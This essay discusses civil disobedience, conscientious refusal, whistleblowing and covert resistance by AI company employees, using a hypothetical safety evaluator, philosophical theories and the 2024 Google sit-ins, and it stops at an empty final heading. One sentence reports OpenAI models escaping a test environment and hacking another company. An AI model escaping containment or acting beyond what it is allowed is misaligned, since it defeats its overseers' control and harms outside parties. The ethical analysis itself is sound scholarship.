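# Civil disobedience and conscientious objection by AI company staff

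## What dissenting AI employees can do, and why philosophers disagree about it

Civil disobedience is the deliberate, open breaking of a law in order to change a law or policy. Philosophers developed their theories of it mainly for citizens who face a state, such as Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay his poll tax to protest slavery, and Rosa Parks, who kept her seat on a bus in Montgomery. They have also written about related acts, such as refusing an order for reasons of conscience, exposing an employer's wrongdoing and resisting in secret. Some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now face a similar problem. They believe their employer is reckless with a technology that could kill many people, and they have to decide what they may do about that while they work there.

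In a hypothetical case, a safety evaluator at a frontier developer in California tests new models before release. One of her tests shows that a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. The company then publishes its safety report without that result and puts the model on sale. She does not know why the result was left out. Somebody may have judged the test unreliable or cared more about the launch date.

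It is not even clear whether the omission broke the law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a report before releasing a model and to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law also forbids false or misleading statements, but an analysis for the California State Assembly notes an exemption for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly distrusted the test might not have violated it.

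### Law, contract and workplace rule

Whether a dissenting employee commits a crime or breaches her contract largely determines who can punish her. A crime is a public wrong, which the state prosecutes whether or not any victim complains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* contrasts crimes with civil wrongs, which a private party has to pursue. Breach of contract is a civil wrong, so the employer must sue or withhold something the employee wants. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

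A workplace rule is weaker than either, since the company alone writes and enforces it, but breaking one can still lead to dismissal. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff for breaking its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research firm auditing a security incident. He says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. The three deny leaking to the press (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The two sides disagree about what happened, but OpenAI publicly accused the three of breaching its policies and trust, and did not need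 to allege a crime to dismiss them.

### Ten acts open to the evaluator

The acts below run roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

1. Internal objection. She tells her manager that the result is missing. This breaks nothing. The California Legislature has even required large frontier developers to run a channel through which staff in certain safety roles can report a catastrophic danger anonymously.

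2. Open letter. She and her colleagues sign a public call for honest safety reports. No law forbids this, though the letter may breach a contract if it disparages the company or reveals something confidential. Signing need not be defiant at all: OpenAI's chief scientist was among the more than 1,000 people who signed a July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

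3. Resignation with public reasons. Leaving in the ordinary way breaks nothing, but a contract may cover what she says afterwards. Some British staff of Google DeepMind found a clause in their contracts that bars them from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google has told staff that it will not enforce the clause against leavers, and has dropped the lifetime element for new hires, without amending existing contracts. British law voids such a term so far as it would stop a protected disclosure, meaning a report of certain failures that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest. A general attack on the company's conduct could fall outside that protection.

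4. Refusal of a task. She declines to sign off the report, or to work on the next launch. Ordinarily this breaks a workplace rule and perhaps her employment contract, and no criminal law. Company matters more than one might expect here. When two or more American workers act together over working conditions, their employer may not fire them for it, on the account of US labour law in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blogger's essay. They may also strike over safety questions that have no bearing on working conditions, but then they lose the protection against dismissal.

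5. Report to a regulator. She takes the missing result to the state's Attorney General. In California this is probably the best protected act on the list after internal objection, for reasons that take a little longer to set out below.

6. Open sit-in. She and others occupy an office and say they will stay until the company publishes the result. They break workplace rules at once, and probably the law of trespass when the company tells them to leave and they remain. Google dismissed US employees in 2024 who had protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, a dispute that included sit-ins, according to a newsletter, HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

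7. Leak of a memo to the press. She gives a journalist an internal memo showing that managers knew of the result. This breaches company policy and almost any confidentiality agreement. Whether it also breaks a law depends on what the memo contains and where she lives.

8. Leak of technical files. She hands over the test materials, the model's answers or company code. Here she breaks contract and policy, and very likely laws on trade secrets as well. The files could also help somebody do the very harm she fears, which is rarely true of a memo about a management decision.

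9. Secret go-slow. She keeps her post and quietly works below her ability. That breaches her contract and the rules of the workplace. For a private employee it would seldom be a crime, but it requires her to deceive her colleagues every day.

10. Covert sabotage. She secretly damages or corrupts the company's work while appearing to do her job. She breaks all three kinds of rule at once, and a good motive does not turn property damage into something other than an offence.

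The more serious acts on this list are not necessarily more likely to be illegal. Reporting an employer to a regulator is more serious than refusing a task, because it can lead the state to act against the employer, yet the law may protect the report but not the refusal.

Under the California Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a superior or authorised colleague inside the company, and may not retaliate against her for doing so. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a breach of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will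 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator seems to fit, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the term's scope as ambiguous. Colleagues outside such roles are protected only when they report a breach of SB 53 itself, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The code does not list newspapers among the recipients of reports.

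Elsewhere in the United States she would have less legal protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but Sayidali and colleagues observe that the risks that worried AI staff in 2024 were not yet illegal. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

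### What philosophers call these acts

The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience, from the American philosopher John Rawls, is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law aimed at changing laws or government policies. Read strictly, this excludes most of what AI staff do. The open letter, the resignation and the refusal break no law, and the go-slow rarely, if ever, breaks one. Only the sit-in resembles the textbook case. But the evaluator does not object to trespass law, so her sit-in would be what theorists call indirect disobedience, which means breaking one law to protest against something else. Parks, by contrast, broke the ordinance she opposed. The evaluator's target is also a company rather than a government, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several scholars who accept banks, universities and other private bodies as proper targets.

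Legal protest has most of the features of civil disobedience but doesn't break the law. Someone who signs a petition or gives a speech may be just as sincere and intent on changing policy as someone who joins a sit-in.

Conscientious refusal, or conscientious objection, means declining to do what a law, an order or a job requires because one judges it wrong. Theorists often treat it as the private counterpart of civil disobedience, meant to keep the refuser from taking part in a wrong rather than to change what others do. The distinction is blurry, since an evaluator who refuses to sign a report may also hope to embarrass the company into correcting it. If she hides her refusal, for example by inventing a scheduling conflict, philosophers call it conscientious evasion, and some take the secrecy as a reason to doubt her sincerity.

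Her refusal may fit better into a less familiar category, which Joel Feinberg and Kent Greenawalt discuss as "rule departures". In a rule departure, an official deliberately does not carry out a duty of office for reasons of conscience. Sometimes this serves the purpose of the office better than obedience would. The category applies to public officials such as jurors, so it has to be stretched somewhat to cover a private employee. But a safety evaluator's job is to find dangers and make them known, and an instruction to keep quiet about one is hard to reconcile with that job.

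Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. Definitions differ on who can receive the disclosure. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* uses the word only for disclosures to people the insider is not authorised to contact, which would exclude a complaint through the company's own hotline. Under the broader definition, the evaluator blows the whistle whether she uses the hotline, goes to the Attorney General or leaks the memo, though these acts have very different legal consequences.

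Uncivil disobedience is Candice Delmas's term for principled disobedience that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sabotage and leaks among the examples. For Delmas, an uncivil act may or may not be justified, depending on the case. Philosophers disagree about where the boundary between civil and uncivil disobedience lies. Edward Snowden secretly copied and leaked classified documents about American surveillance, then identified himself and defended what he had done. William Scheuerman and Kimberley Brownlee count that as civil disobedience because he took responsibility afterwards. Delmas would also require openness at the time of the act. If the evaluator illegally leaks the memo and gives her name a week later, the two sides will classify her act differently.

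### Why the question is live, and five answers to it

Conflicts of this kind had already occurred by 2022, when *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues) took the departures of Timnit Gebru from Google and Frances Haugen from Facebook as its starting point. By late 2026, insiders fear harm on a larger scale, and more of them say so. After OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September, staff at several developers began organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, asked workers to consider either leaving or using their leverage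 from inside. They have that leverage for now because researchers are scarce, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It may not last, since the Astral Codex Ten essay warns that AI could begin to make these researchers obsolete as early as next year. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that events often move too fast to wait for legislation, and urges staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out.

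Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong for the evaluator to object internally. Philosophers disagree about the options further down the list, largely because they start from different facts about her situation.

Rawls and his successors would let a dissenting employee break the law openly and under her own name, as an appeal to the public's sense of justice, if she accepts the penalty. Defenders of conscientious refusal focus on her own part in the wrong, and hold that she may decline the work or leave it even if the company will carry on without her. Many writers on whistleblowing think that her knowledge can oblige her to warn people, either because a warning would prevent serious harm or, as Michael Davis argues, because silence would make her complicit. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, raises the possibility that whistleblowing demands too much sacrifice to be a duty. Delmas and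 others who defend covert resistance say that secrecy, and in some cases sabotage, can be justified when the injustice is grave and open protest would achieve too little. Others hold that in a working democracy she should keep to lawful means, because she may be wrong about the danger and nobody has given her the authority to decide for everyone else.

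## Breaking rules openly to appeal to the public

The philosophers most willing to let an evaluator at an AI company break a law openly assume a society that mostly works. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls limits his theory to a "nearly just" society, meaning a mostly well-ordered democracy that still commits some serious injustices. He sees little difficulty in the case of a corrupt and unjust regime, because if people may overturn it, they may surely oppose it peacefully. The difficult case is a citizen who accepts the constitution but believes that a majority acting under it has done something gravely wrong. She has a duty to obey the majority's laws, but she also has a right to defend her liberties and a duty to oppose injustice, and she may be unable to do all three at once.

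Rawls resolves the conflict by treating the illegal act as a kind of public speech. The protester tells the majority that, in her considered opinion, it is violating principles of justice it already accepts, and she asks it to reconsider. The majority still makes the decision. This is the best reason for someone in the evaluator's position to find the view attractive, because she needs no special authority to make an appeal, even if she turns out to be wrong about the danger.

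### Why the protester must be open, peaceful and ready to pay

Most of Rawls's conditions on civil disobedience follow from its purpose, which is to appeal to the public. The appeal has to reach its audience, so the protester acts in public. It also has to give a reason the audience can recognise, so she invokes the community's shared idea of justice rather than her religion, her private morality or her own interests.

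Violence gets in the way of the message. Rawls writes that civil disobedience may "warn and admonish" but is not itself a threat, and someone who gives way out of fear has not changed their mind about what is just. He adds that interfering with other people's civil liberties also tends to obscure the point. (He does not say whether damaging property counts as violence, and later philosophers disagree about it.)

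The protester waits for the police and accepts the legal penalty mainly to show that she is sincere. Rawls observes that it is hard to convince other people that one is acting from conscience, and hard even to be sure of it oneself. Accepting the penalty also shows fidelity to law, since she breaks one law while submitting to the system that enforces it. An AI researcher especially needs to show her sincerity because her motives are easy to doubt. She might hold a grudge or want to work for a competitor.

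Legal appeals come first because they might succeed without anyone breaking the law. A protester also cannot yet say that the public refused to listen if the public has never heard the complaint.

These conditions make sense only for someone who thinks the appeal could work. Rawls contrasts this person with the militant, who believes the majority's sense of justice is mistaken or has no effect. The militant has no reason to address the majority and may try to escape punishment. Whether the conditions make sense for the evaluator therefore depends largely on whether she expects the public to respond in time to matter. Where people can expect a response, Rawls thinks restrained disobedience makes a constitution more stable. He lists it alongside free elections and independent courts as a way of correcting injustice.

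Martin Luther King Jr. shared much of this view but put more weight on pressure. In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail", written after his arrest in Alabama in 1963, he held that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty, and that direct action should create a crisis severe enough to force negotiations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, after the Montgomery bus boycott, King thought appeals to conscience insufficient without disruption and "some form of constructive coercive power". This matters for AI staff because their labour is scarce. If fifty researchers sit in a lobby for a week, the company loses a week of their work. On Rawls's account that loss is incidental, and a protest that makes it the main point starts to look like a threat. King could accept the loss as a way to make managers negotiate.

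### The five parts of publicity

Being "public" can mean several things, and a protester can do some of them without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates five:

- Openness: the evaluator sits down in the lobby during working hours, where everyone can see her.
- Non-anonymity: she wears her badge and gives her name.
- Advance warning: she tells the authorities beforehand what she is going to do.
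- Taking responsibility: she stays, or comes forward later, to answer for the act.
- Appeal to shared principles: her banner invokes something that most of the public already believes.

According to the encyclopedia, Rawls requires the first four, as does Hugo Bedau, an American philosopher whose 1961 work Rawls relies on. Rawls also seems to build the appeal to shared principles into his definition. Advance warning is the hardest to defend. Ronald Dworkin and Brian Smart object that it gives the authorities a chance to stop the protest. If anti-nuclear activists announce that they will trespass on a military base, they will find the gate guarded and nobody will hear their message. A company can stop a protest by its staff even faster than an army can, because it only has to deactivate a few badges.

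Kent Greenawalt replies that the protester need only take responsibility afterwards, and Brownlee and Scheuerman take the same view of Snowden's leaks. All three would drop the requirements of openness and non-anonymity as well as advance warning, because each can defeat the attempt to communicate. For a sit-in, it is enough to drop the warning. People who occupy an office are visible and identifiable anyway, so secrecy beforehand deprives the audience of very little. Rawls's own wording may allow this. He says that civil disobedience takes place "with fair notice", but when he later explains its role, he describes notice that the protester thinks the majority is acting unjustly. She can give that notice without saying when or where she will protest.

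The reply is less convincing when the act itself is hidden. A person who leaks a document anonymously can see how the public reacts before deciding whether to come forward. If she does come forward, that is weaker evidence of her sincerity than an arrest on the spot would have been.

### Three conditions for a justified protest

An act can fit the definition of civil disobedience and still be unjustified. Rawls sets three further conditions, which he calls presumptions because he expects exceptions.

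Rawls's first condition is that the injustice is serious and clear, such as a violation of basic equal liberties that people can recognise without studying how institutions work. Denying a minority the vote is an example. He would normally exclude protests against tax policy, because opinions about it rest on theory, statistics and hunches, so protesters can't easily rule out their own bias or convince others of their good faith. A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe seems to raise similar problems. This is probably the largest obstacle to justifying civil disobedience by AI staff on the liberal view, though many philosophers think Rawls's condition is too narrow.

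The second condition is that civil disobedience be a last resort. For Rawls, this means protesters must have made normal appeals in good faith and found the majority immovable or apathetic. They need not exhaust every legal means, since they could always give another speech. In extreme cases, they need not make normal appeals first.

The third condition is coordination with other groups. If one minority may break the law over its grievance, so may every other minority that has suffered as much and tried as hard to remedy it. If they all did so at once, they could weaken respect for the constitution, and the public could not take in so many appeals. Rawls considers having the groups draw lots or take turns, but calls this unrealistic. He suggests instead that they form an alliance and agree on the overall level of protest. Because injured people tend to overrate their own claims, he also advises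 each group to assume that the others' claims are as strong as its own.

Dissenting AI staff already have competing complaints. HR NEWS reports that Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, said in an interview that attention to "rogue" models excuses leaders from answering for decisions they are making now. The evaluator's colleagues might argue instead that a row about present contracts distracts people from a larger danger. If both groups occupied the same lobby in the same month, reporters would struggle to explain what the staff wanted. To coordinate, the groups would need to discuss dates and demands beforehand, and each would sometimes have to let the other go first.

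Failure to coordinate with other groups shouldn't rule out a protest, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may be no time to coordinate and that other groups may refuse, neither of which seems to make a protest wrong. An evaluator who learns of a missing result a week before a launch, for example, has little time to coordinate.

Meeting the three conditions gives someone a right to protest, but Rawls thinks she should still ask whether using it is wise. A protest that confuses the public and provokes harsh retaliation may be within her rights but still a mistake. She must also consider possible harm to innocent third parties.

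### The Google sit-ins of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Courthouse News' *Google employees claim they were unlawfully fired after Palestine demonstration* (2025) describes the protest in detail, with much of its account coming from a lawsuit the workers later brought. In Sunnyvale, about 20 employees entered the office of Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, who was not there. They hung banners, and one of them read out their demands on a livestream. They wanted Google to drop Nimbus, end what they called a culture of intimidation towards Arab, Palestinian and Muslim staff, and address the contract's effects on employees' mental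 health.

Alba and Love (2024) report that the sit-ins lasted nearly ten hours. More than 100 people took part in the day's protests, including some in Seattle, according to OPB's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024). Most of the group in Kurian's office left when security told them to. NBC Miami's *Google terminates 28 employees after multicity protests* confirms that police arrested five people who stayed in Sunnyvale and four in New York on trespassing charges.

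Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. The organisers, a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid, put the total at about 50, and Google declined to confirm it, according to National Review.

The protest met nearly every part of the publicity requirement. The employees chanted in common areas, showed their faces and broadcast what they were doing. Some colleagues who did not join in acted as go-betweens with security, and nine former employees later put their names to the lawsuit. No advance warning to Google appears in the press accounts.

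It was also peaceful, in that none of these accounts reports an injury. But Google said protesters had blocked colleagues from company facilities, and it wrote in some personnel files that they had made people feel unsafe. If they did block colleagues, Rawls would think they had made their message less clear. The workers called the protest peaceful and "non-disruptive" in a later complaint, according to ABC News' *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*. Ten hours in an executive's office is hard to describe as non-disruptive, and King would not have felt the need to describe it that way.

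The protesters have a good case that they acted as a last resort. Employees had organised against Nimbus since 2021, and one dismissed worker told OPB that they had raised it with Google's leadership, spoken at company meetings and handed out fliers. India Today NE's *Google fires 28 employees protesting against its cloud-computing contract with Israel* reports the group's complaint that Google had not responded to its concerns for three years. But Rawls was thinking of appeals to a political majority, and the workers had appealed to their employer.

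It is much harder to settle whether the injustice was clear. The protesters appealed to human rights, which most people accept, and Courthouse News reports that Google's lawyers had worried that its services could be linked to violations in the West Bank. But the facts were in dispute, since Google said that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, according to the Cupertino Courier (2024). Rawls also restricted his conditions, for simplicity, to injustices within one society, while the people the protesters wanted to protect lived abroad. A strict follower of Rawls would probably conclude that the sit-ins were civil disobedience but did not clearly meet his test for justifying it.

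The employees acted together on both coasts and combined several groups' grievances into one set of demands. This may have made the message harder to follow, and it also mattered in court.

### What the protesters paid and what they achieved

Those who stayed let the police arrest them, which is the main part of accepting punishment. No Tech for Apartheid (2024) says that Google also dismissed people who had not directly taken part in the sit-ins. If so, Google punished some employees who had never chosen to accept punishment.

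Many of the dismissed workers fought to get their jobs back. Philosophers disagree about whether people who commit civil disobedience may do this, but Candice Delmas requires only that they submit to arrest and prosecution. The workers also claimed that the law had protected their protest. On Rawls's view, their protest can still count as civil disobedience if they would have gone ahead even knowing that the law did not protect it.

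In late April 2024 they filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces US law on collective action by workers. NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), a docket that matches the charge, lists the case as open, with no decision. NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings*, as of May 2026, lists it as closed and gives no reason. The docket copy may be older, since the trade publication HR Dive reported that the charge was still open in September 2025. Neither page shows a ruling on whether labour law protected the sit-ins.

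The lawsuits have gone a little further. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let the former employees proceed with a claim under Title VII, the federal law that bans discrimination at work and forbids employers to punish people for opposing it. She dismissed some of their claims under state and local law. JNS's *Judge allows retaliation claims in ex-Google employee’s lawsuit over Israel protest* describes a similar ruling in New York in July 2026, on a suit by the engineer Joelle Skaf. The judge let her retaliation claim proceed, though he said Google's arguments might succeed in the end. He dismissed her whistleblower claim because she had not plausibly alleged that she reasonably believed Google was breaking anti-genocide laws, or that she had told the company she thought its conduct was illegal.

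Neither judge has decided that Google acted unlawfully. The federal claim that survived in the California case depends on the workers' complaints about discrimination inside Google, and opposition to Nimbus alone would not have supported it. Neither Courthouse News nor HR Dive reports what became of the trespass charges.

The sit-ins did not stop Google from pursuing military work. The company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, and it announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026. But the dismissals did publicise the protesters' cause. Liguori says she first learned of Nimbus from the news that Google had fired people for protesting against it. She later helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office. She is one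 employee, not a political majority, but her case suggests that news of a penalty can reach people whom the protest itself did not.

### A sit-in over AI safety

Suppose the evaluator has told her manager about the missing result, used the internal channel and reported to the Attorney General, but the company is still selling the model. She and a dozen colleagues sit down in the lobby, give their names to the press and wait for the police. Whether the liberal view supports them depends largely on what they demand.

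Protesters who demand that the company stop building frontier AI need the public to accept a disputed forecast first. They could more easily defend a demand that the company publish the result or explain in public why it distrusts the test. California already requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so the protesters would be invoking a principle that a legislature has endorsed. People who think the danger is exaggerated can still object to a company hiding a bad result. This demand also fits a less noticed part of Rawls's first condition, his preference for protesting against injustices that obstruct the correction of other injustices, because voters cannot respond to a risk that a company has concealed from them. But if managers left the result out because the test was faulty, the protesters would have accused them of a wrong they did not commit.

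It is also harder for the evaluator to show the public her evidence than it was for the Nimbus protesters. She can be open about who she is and what she wants, but she shouldn't publish details that would help someone make a weapon, so the public would have to take much of her story on trust. Her willingness to face arrest can show that she is sincere, but she could still have misread the test. She could ask the company to let an independent expert examine the result, so that the public could learn whether she was right without seeing the dangerous parts.

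She should expect to lose her job. In July 2026, NLRB lawyers advised that Microsoft had acted lawfully when it dismissed two employees for holding a protest about Gaza on its property (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). According to OnLabor's *September 4, 2026* (2026), the lawyers reasoned that the protest's goals, which included cutting Microsoft's ties with the Israeli government, were too remote from the employees' working conditions. Dismissing an employee for protesting about danger to the general public could be lawful for the same reason.

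A protest might have a better chance of legal protection if it grew out of earlier group complaints about the workplace, for example that managers punish staff who report bad results, though this would not excuse any trespass. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026) contrasts the Microsoft case with a 2024 decision about Home Depot, a chain of hardware shops. In that decision, the National Labor Relations Board protected an employee who refused to remove a "BLM" message from a work apron, because the refusal followed from group complaints about racial discrimination at that shop. Under the decision, working conditions need only be one of the protest's aims, even if other aims matter more. A lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* warns that such cases depend heavily on their facts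 and that a future board could decide differently.

Dismissal would not be much of a sacrifice for some AI researchers, because another developer would hire them within days. Their skills are scarce, which gives them leverage but also makes losing a job weaker evidence of sincerity. Being arrested or forfeiting a large amount of equity would be stronger evidence.

Milder protest may also put jobs at risk. According to Computer Weekly, a DeepMind engineer who criticised Google's work for the Israeli military in emails, internal forums and fliers says the company dismissed them for it in September 2025. Google disputes this account. If staff can lose their jobs over fliers, a sit-in may be only slightly more likely to get them dismissed, although it adds the risk of a criminal record.

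The greatest difficulty may be time, because an appeal works only after people have heard it, thought about it and put pressure on someone who can act. The Google employees organised for three years before they held their sit-in, and the company was still taking on military work two years later. If the evaluator thinks the model could help someone build a weapon this month, she has much less reason to rely on changing the majority's mind.

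## Refusing to take part

An evaluator can refuse to sign a misleading safety report right away, without having to change the public's mind. Refusal is therefore an option for someone who thinks a public appeal would fail or come too late.

Rawls defines conscientious refusal as noncompliance with a more or less direct legal order. The authorities give the order to a particular person, so they normally find out whether she obeys. His examples include Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag and soldiers who refuse a command they think is manifestly immoral. An evaluator whose manager tells her to sign a report is in a similar position. The instruction is not a legal order, but her manager will notice if she doesn't sign.

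Unlike protesters who appeal to the majority's sense of justice, refusers may have religious or personal reasons that few others accept, and they may not expect to change any policy. Rawls writes that refusers hope they will never need to disobey, and do not look for occasions to do so.

The refuser need not try everything else first, because refusal isn't mainly an appeal. A soldier does not have to obey an inherently evil command while he waits for a higher authority to hear his complaint. Likewise, the evaluator can decline to sign before using the company's internal channel.

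The evaluator still needs a good reason to refuse. On Rawls's account, a soldier may refuse an order if he reasonably and conscientiously believes that it plainly violates the moral principles of war, because his duty not to become the agent of grave injustice to others then outweighs his duty to obey. The evaluator doesn't know why her result is missing, so she may not be able to say that signing would be plainly wrong. But she can tell her manager that she won't sign until someone explains the omission. If the explanation is good, her refusal will have delayed the company by a few days at most.

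Rawls also thinks that if a state is likely enough to fight unjust wars, a citizen may have a duty to stay out of its army altogether. He notes that a serving soldier may find it impossible to resist an order. By the same reasoning, a researcher could turn down a job at a frontier developer.

### The charge of hand-washing

Hugo Bedau called private refusal "personal hand-washing". The refuser avoids taking part in the wrong, but it still happens. If an evaluator declines to sign off on a model, her manager may ask a colleague to do it, and the company may launch the model on schedule.

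The political theorist Emanuela Ceva replies in *Political Justification through Democratic Participation* (2015) that conscientious objection is itself a way of taking part in politics. People who must live under a rule should have a say in it, and an objector gets that say by refusing to follow the rule and giving her reasons. On this view, a democracy has a political reason to make room for objectors, apart from any concern for their peace of mind.

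Ceva's argument applies less well to companies, because employees don't normally have a right to help make the rules. But a refusal can still alert people to a decision they would otherwise have missed. Managers who need a new signatory will know that the evaluator thought the report was misleading, and can't later claim they didn't know.

Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), thinks people who break the law in open, communicative protest have a stronger claim to respect than private objectors, although liberal societies tend to treat private objectors more gently. Her reason is that open dissenters give better evidence of a sincere moral conviction. Someone with such a conviction acts consistently with it, holds other people to the same standard, accepts the risks of acting on it and tries to explain it to others.

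An evaluator who asks for a transfer and claims she wants to learn new skills does badly on Brownlee's tests, because she neither takes a risk nor explains herself. She would do much better by writing to her team that she won't sign because a result is missing.

The tests are harder to apply when openness would hurt someone else. *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, points out that Thoreau publicised his refusal to pay tax but kept quiet about helping escaped slaves. Telling the authorities would have exposed the people he was helping. The evaluator is not hiding anybody, so she has less excuse for secrecy, though she may reasonably fear for her job.

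### Integrity and complicity

Defenders of a right to refuse usually appeal to the refuser's integrity or to her wish not to be complicit in a wrong.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses integrity using an example that resembles the position of AI staff. George, a chemist who badly needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches them. If George declines, the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will probably work faster. If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Williams thinks this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. He argues that George can't have commitments of his own if he must set aside even the deepest ones whenever someone worse would take his place.

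The argument from complicity instead concerns the people who suffer the harm. In *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz (2000) argues that people are accountable for a harm they intentionally take part in, even if it would have happened without them. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that hardly any single crew made a difference, though together they burned the city. An engineer who says the company would only hire someone else is offering an excuse similar to the one each crew could have given, that its own part changed nothing.

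It is harder to say how close to the harm someone must be. Before Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind, she worked on using AI to help Britain's electricity grid waste less energy. She still felt implicated in Google's contract with the Israeli government and described her job as "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). She worried that good projects made the company look better than it was. Her work therefore had some connection to the harm, but a much weaker one than building tools for the military would have had.

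Some engineers don't find out what their work is for until it is too late to refuse. Silbermann, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, quotes a Google worker who learned that the software she was proudest of writing had been sold to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. A right to refuse would not have helped her, because nobody had told her what the software would be used for.

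### What doctors' refusals suggest about engineers

Philosophers have debated refusal at work mostly in the context of medicine, where some doctors will not perform abortions or help patients to die. Julian Savulescu and Udo Schuklenk (2017) reject such refusals in *Doctors Have No Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying, Abortion or Contraception*. They argue that people choose to become doctors, that society gives the profession a monopoly on certain services, and that patients are entitled to legal care whatever their doctor believes, so somebody who can't provide that care should choose another job.

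In *Conscientious Objection in Health Care*, Mark Wicclair (2011) argues for accommodating many objectors within limits that protect patients. He argues that a doctor who acts against her core moral beliefs can suffer lasting guilt and lose self-respect. Dan Brock (2008) sets out a widely held compromise in *Conscientious Refusal by Physicians and Pharmacists*. A doctor may refuse to provide a service if she tells the patient that it exists and refers the patient to a willing colleague, and if this does not place an unreasonable burden on the patient. On this view, the profession as a whole, rather than each doctor, owes the patient the service.

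Most of these limits exist because a patient needs help, often urgently. An engineer who declines to adapt a model for drone targeting doesn't usually leave anyone without help they need. Her employer loses some time and gives the work to someone else. Engineers also have no legal monopoly on building AI. Her claim to refuse looks stronger than the doctor's in these respects.

The argument from free choice applies better to AI company staff, since nobody drafted them. But employers change what they ask staff to do. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so someone who joined before then could fairly say she had not signed up for military work.

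If an engineer is easy to replace, her employer can accommodate her refusal with little disruption, just as a hospital can accommodate a doctor's refusal when another doctor is free. But her refusal is then unlikely to stop the project. She can accept that if she is refusing for the sake of her integrity, but probably not if she hopes to prevent a catastrophe. For that, she would need scarce skills or many colleagues refusing with her.

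Some of the medical limits still seem fair for engineers. An engineer who objects to a task should refuse early enough for the company to reassign it, and hand over what she has done in a usable state. She needn't find her own replacement, because her manager can do that. She can't reasonably expect to keep a job if she refuses most of the work. And she shouldn't walk away from a task while other people's safety depends on it, such as a half-finished repair to a system already in use.

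The last limit matters most for the safety evaluator, because the public relies on her tests somewhat as patients rely on a doctor. If she refuses to test the next model, the company may release it with less testing. She would usually do better to run the tests and refuse only to sign a report that leaves out the results.

### From Project Maven to the Pentagon letters

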